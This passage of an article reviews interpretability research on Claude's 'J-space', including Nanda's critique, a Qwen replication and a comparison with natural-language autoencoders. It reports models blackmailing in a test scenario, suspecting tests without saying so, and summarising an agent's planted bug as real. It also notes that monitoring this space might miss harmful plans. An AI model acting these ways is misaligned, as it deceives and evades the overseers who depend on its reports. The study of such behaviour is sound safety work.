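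Nanda finds it fairly persuasive that these words appear, but he is more cautious about the results of removing them. Removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes affects what it does next, so banning the word from its output might have had some of the same effect. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the model didn't blackmail anyone even in the runs where it never mentioned a test.

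Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change the model's unwritten reasoning through training. They stopped Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that appeal to ethical principles. Then, without asking for any reflection, they had it read transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and summarise the agent's progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, the model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words like "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the lens. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to the model without this training. On a second test of honesty, removal undid only part of the improvement. Nanda likes the experiment but considers it weak evidence for the J-space, since other theories of how models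 work could have suggested the same training.

### What the lens misses

Each J-lens direction belongs to a single token, so the lens can't show the full name of a concept that takes several. In the blackmail scenario, it shows "black" and "ext" rather than "blackmail" and "extortion". A reader can guess the rest in this case, but not always. Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant that learns a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from passages written to lead up to that word. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's internal activity, which changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the two names hadn't worked. However, the variant sometimes shows the final answer without the intermediate steps.

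A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs or one that has just read a sentence about eight spiders. Chalmers raised this difficulty about "kill" and "humans". Similarly, the lens probably wouldn't settle why Haiku gave wrong answers after harmful requests, because "dangerous" and "refuse" would fit both explanations.

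Gurnee and colleagues also can't make sense of some readings, and they don't know whether these are noise or something they have failed to recognise. They can't tell whether the early layers hold no reportable concepts or whether the lens can't read them. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every harmful plan, because a behaviour practised often enough in training might bypass it, as handling line breaks does.

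Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the J-lens in the first group. The J-lens can show the values 21, 42 and 49 in sequence, but not how the model multiplies 21 by 2.

The paper takes its title from a larger claim, that the J-space resembles a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a shared system makes it available to many parts of the brain at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a later, neuronal version of the theory, see close parallels with the J-space, but some of Dehaene's colleagues who study AI consciousness consider the case for a workspace inconclusive. The evidence about reasoning from the swaps doesn't depend on this comparison with the brain.

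### Replication outside Anthropic

Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic's researchers working on Anthropic's models, whose weights nobody else can inspect. The researchers have released code for the method, and they gave Nanda an early draft. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used it to repeat several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They averaged over 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which is probably enough, since the original paper reports good results with as few as ten.

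| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts behind words in other languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Changing the item a model reports thinking of | Weak but positive effect |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but with a simpler explanation |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

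The two-step result is the most worrying. Swapping the intermediate concept did change answers, but swapping the final answer always worked better. This is what we would see if "France" and "Paris" were simply similar directions and the model never took an intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and contained too many such pairs. He thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. These explanations are reasonable but untested, so for now the best evidence that unwritten steps cause answers comes from Claude. The Gemma example in *J-Space* adds little because it only involves reading the activations of one prompt, without changing them.

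Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. He expected something like this before he saw the paper. He is less sure about the paper's more detailed claims, such as exactly where in the model this storage begins and ends.

Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". His group also found that these tokens appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, as with the joke "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When the researchers subtracted the tokens' directions, the model was less likely to notice the pun and more likely to recommend eggs. This hints that models represent what they are about to work out as well as the results. The group calls the finding preliminary. They chose the example replies by hand, and removing the directions without pushing the model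 the other way had little effect.

### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural-language autoencoders*, from May 2026, avoids the single-word limit by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. Researchers jointly train one model, the verbaliser, to turn the activation into a description and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description is supposed to be.

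This check can miss false explanations because the two models learn together and can adapt to each other. The verbaliser might write that the user is angry whenever a certain pattern appears, and the reconstructor might learn to turn "angry" back into that pattern, although it has nothing to do with anger. The reconstruction would then be accurate even though the sentence was false. Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk in a related method by fixing the reconstructor in advance. They suspect that this method produces fewer invented claims, but it explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, and they report that natural-language autoencoders reconstruct considerably more.

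Researchers therefore need checks that don't rely on reconstruction. In one check, they steer a model towards treating a conversation as a test and see whether the descriptions mention tests more often. In another, they rewrite artificial-looking test prompts to resemble real use, which should make such mentions rarer. The autoencoders passed both checks, and the J-lens scores also moved in the expected direction when Gurnee and colleagues repeated the checks with it.

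They also compared the two methods on transcripts from Opus 4.6. Of roughly 94,000 places where the model was about to reply, the autoencoders flagged 198 where it seemed to suspect a test but didn't mention it. The researchers gave each place a J-lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". A randomly chosen flagged place had a higher score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods work differently, but Nanda points out that both rely on how the model represents words, so they could share some errors.

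The autoencoder and the J-lens disagree about a case in which a distressed user writes to Opus 4.6 in English late at night, mentions drinking vodka, and gets a reply entirely in Russian. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model took the user to be Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens shows nothing specifically Russian at those positions. The model may have formed a vague impression that the lens can't express in single words, or the verbaliser's descriptions may be unfounded, perhaps influenced by what comes later in similar texts.

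Gurnee and colleagues used this case in a test of AI agents that investigate transcripts. The test covered 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. Agents with the J-lens did about as well as agents with the autoencoders on four transcripts, but on this one they scored 6.0 out of 10 against 9.9. The answers counted as correct came from the earlier autoencoder study, so an agent with the J-lens would lose points for not confirming a representation even if the model didn't have it. To settle whether it did, someone could remove whatever the autoencoder describes as Russian at the start of the message and see whether the model then replies in English.
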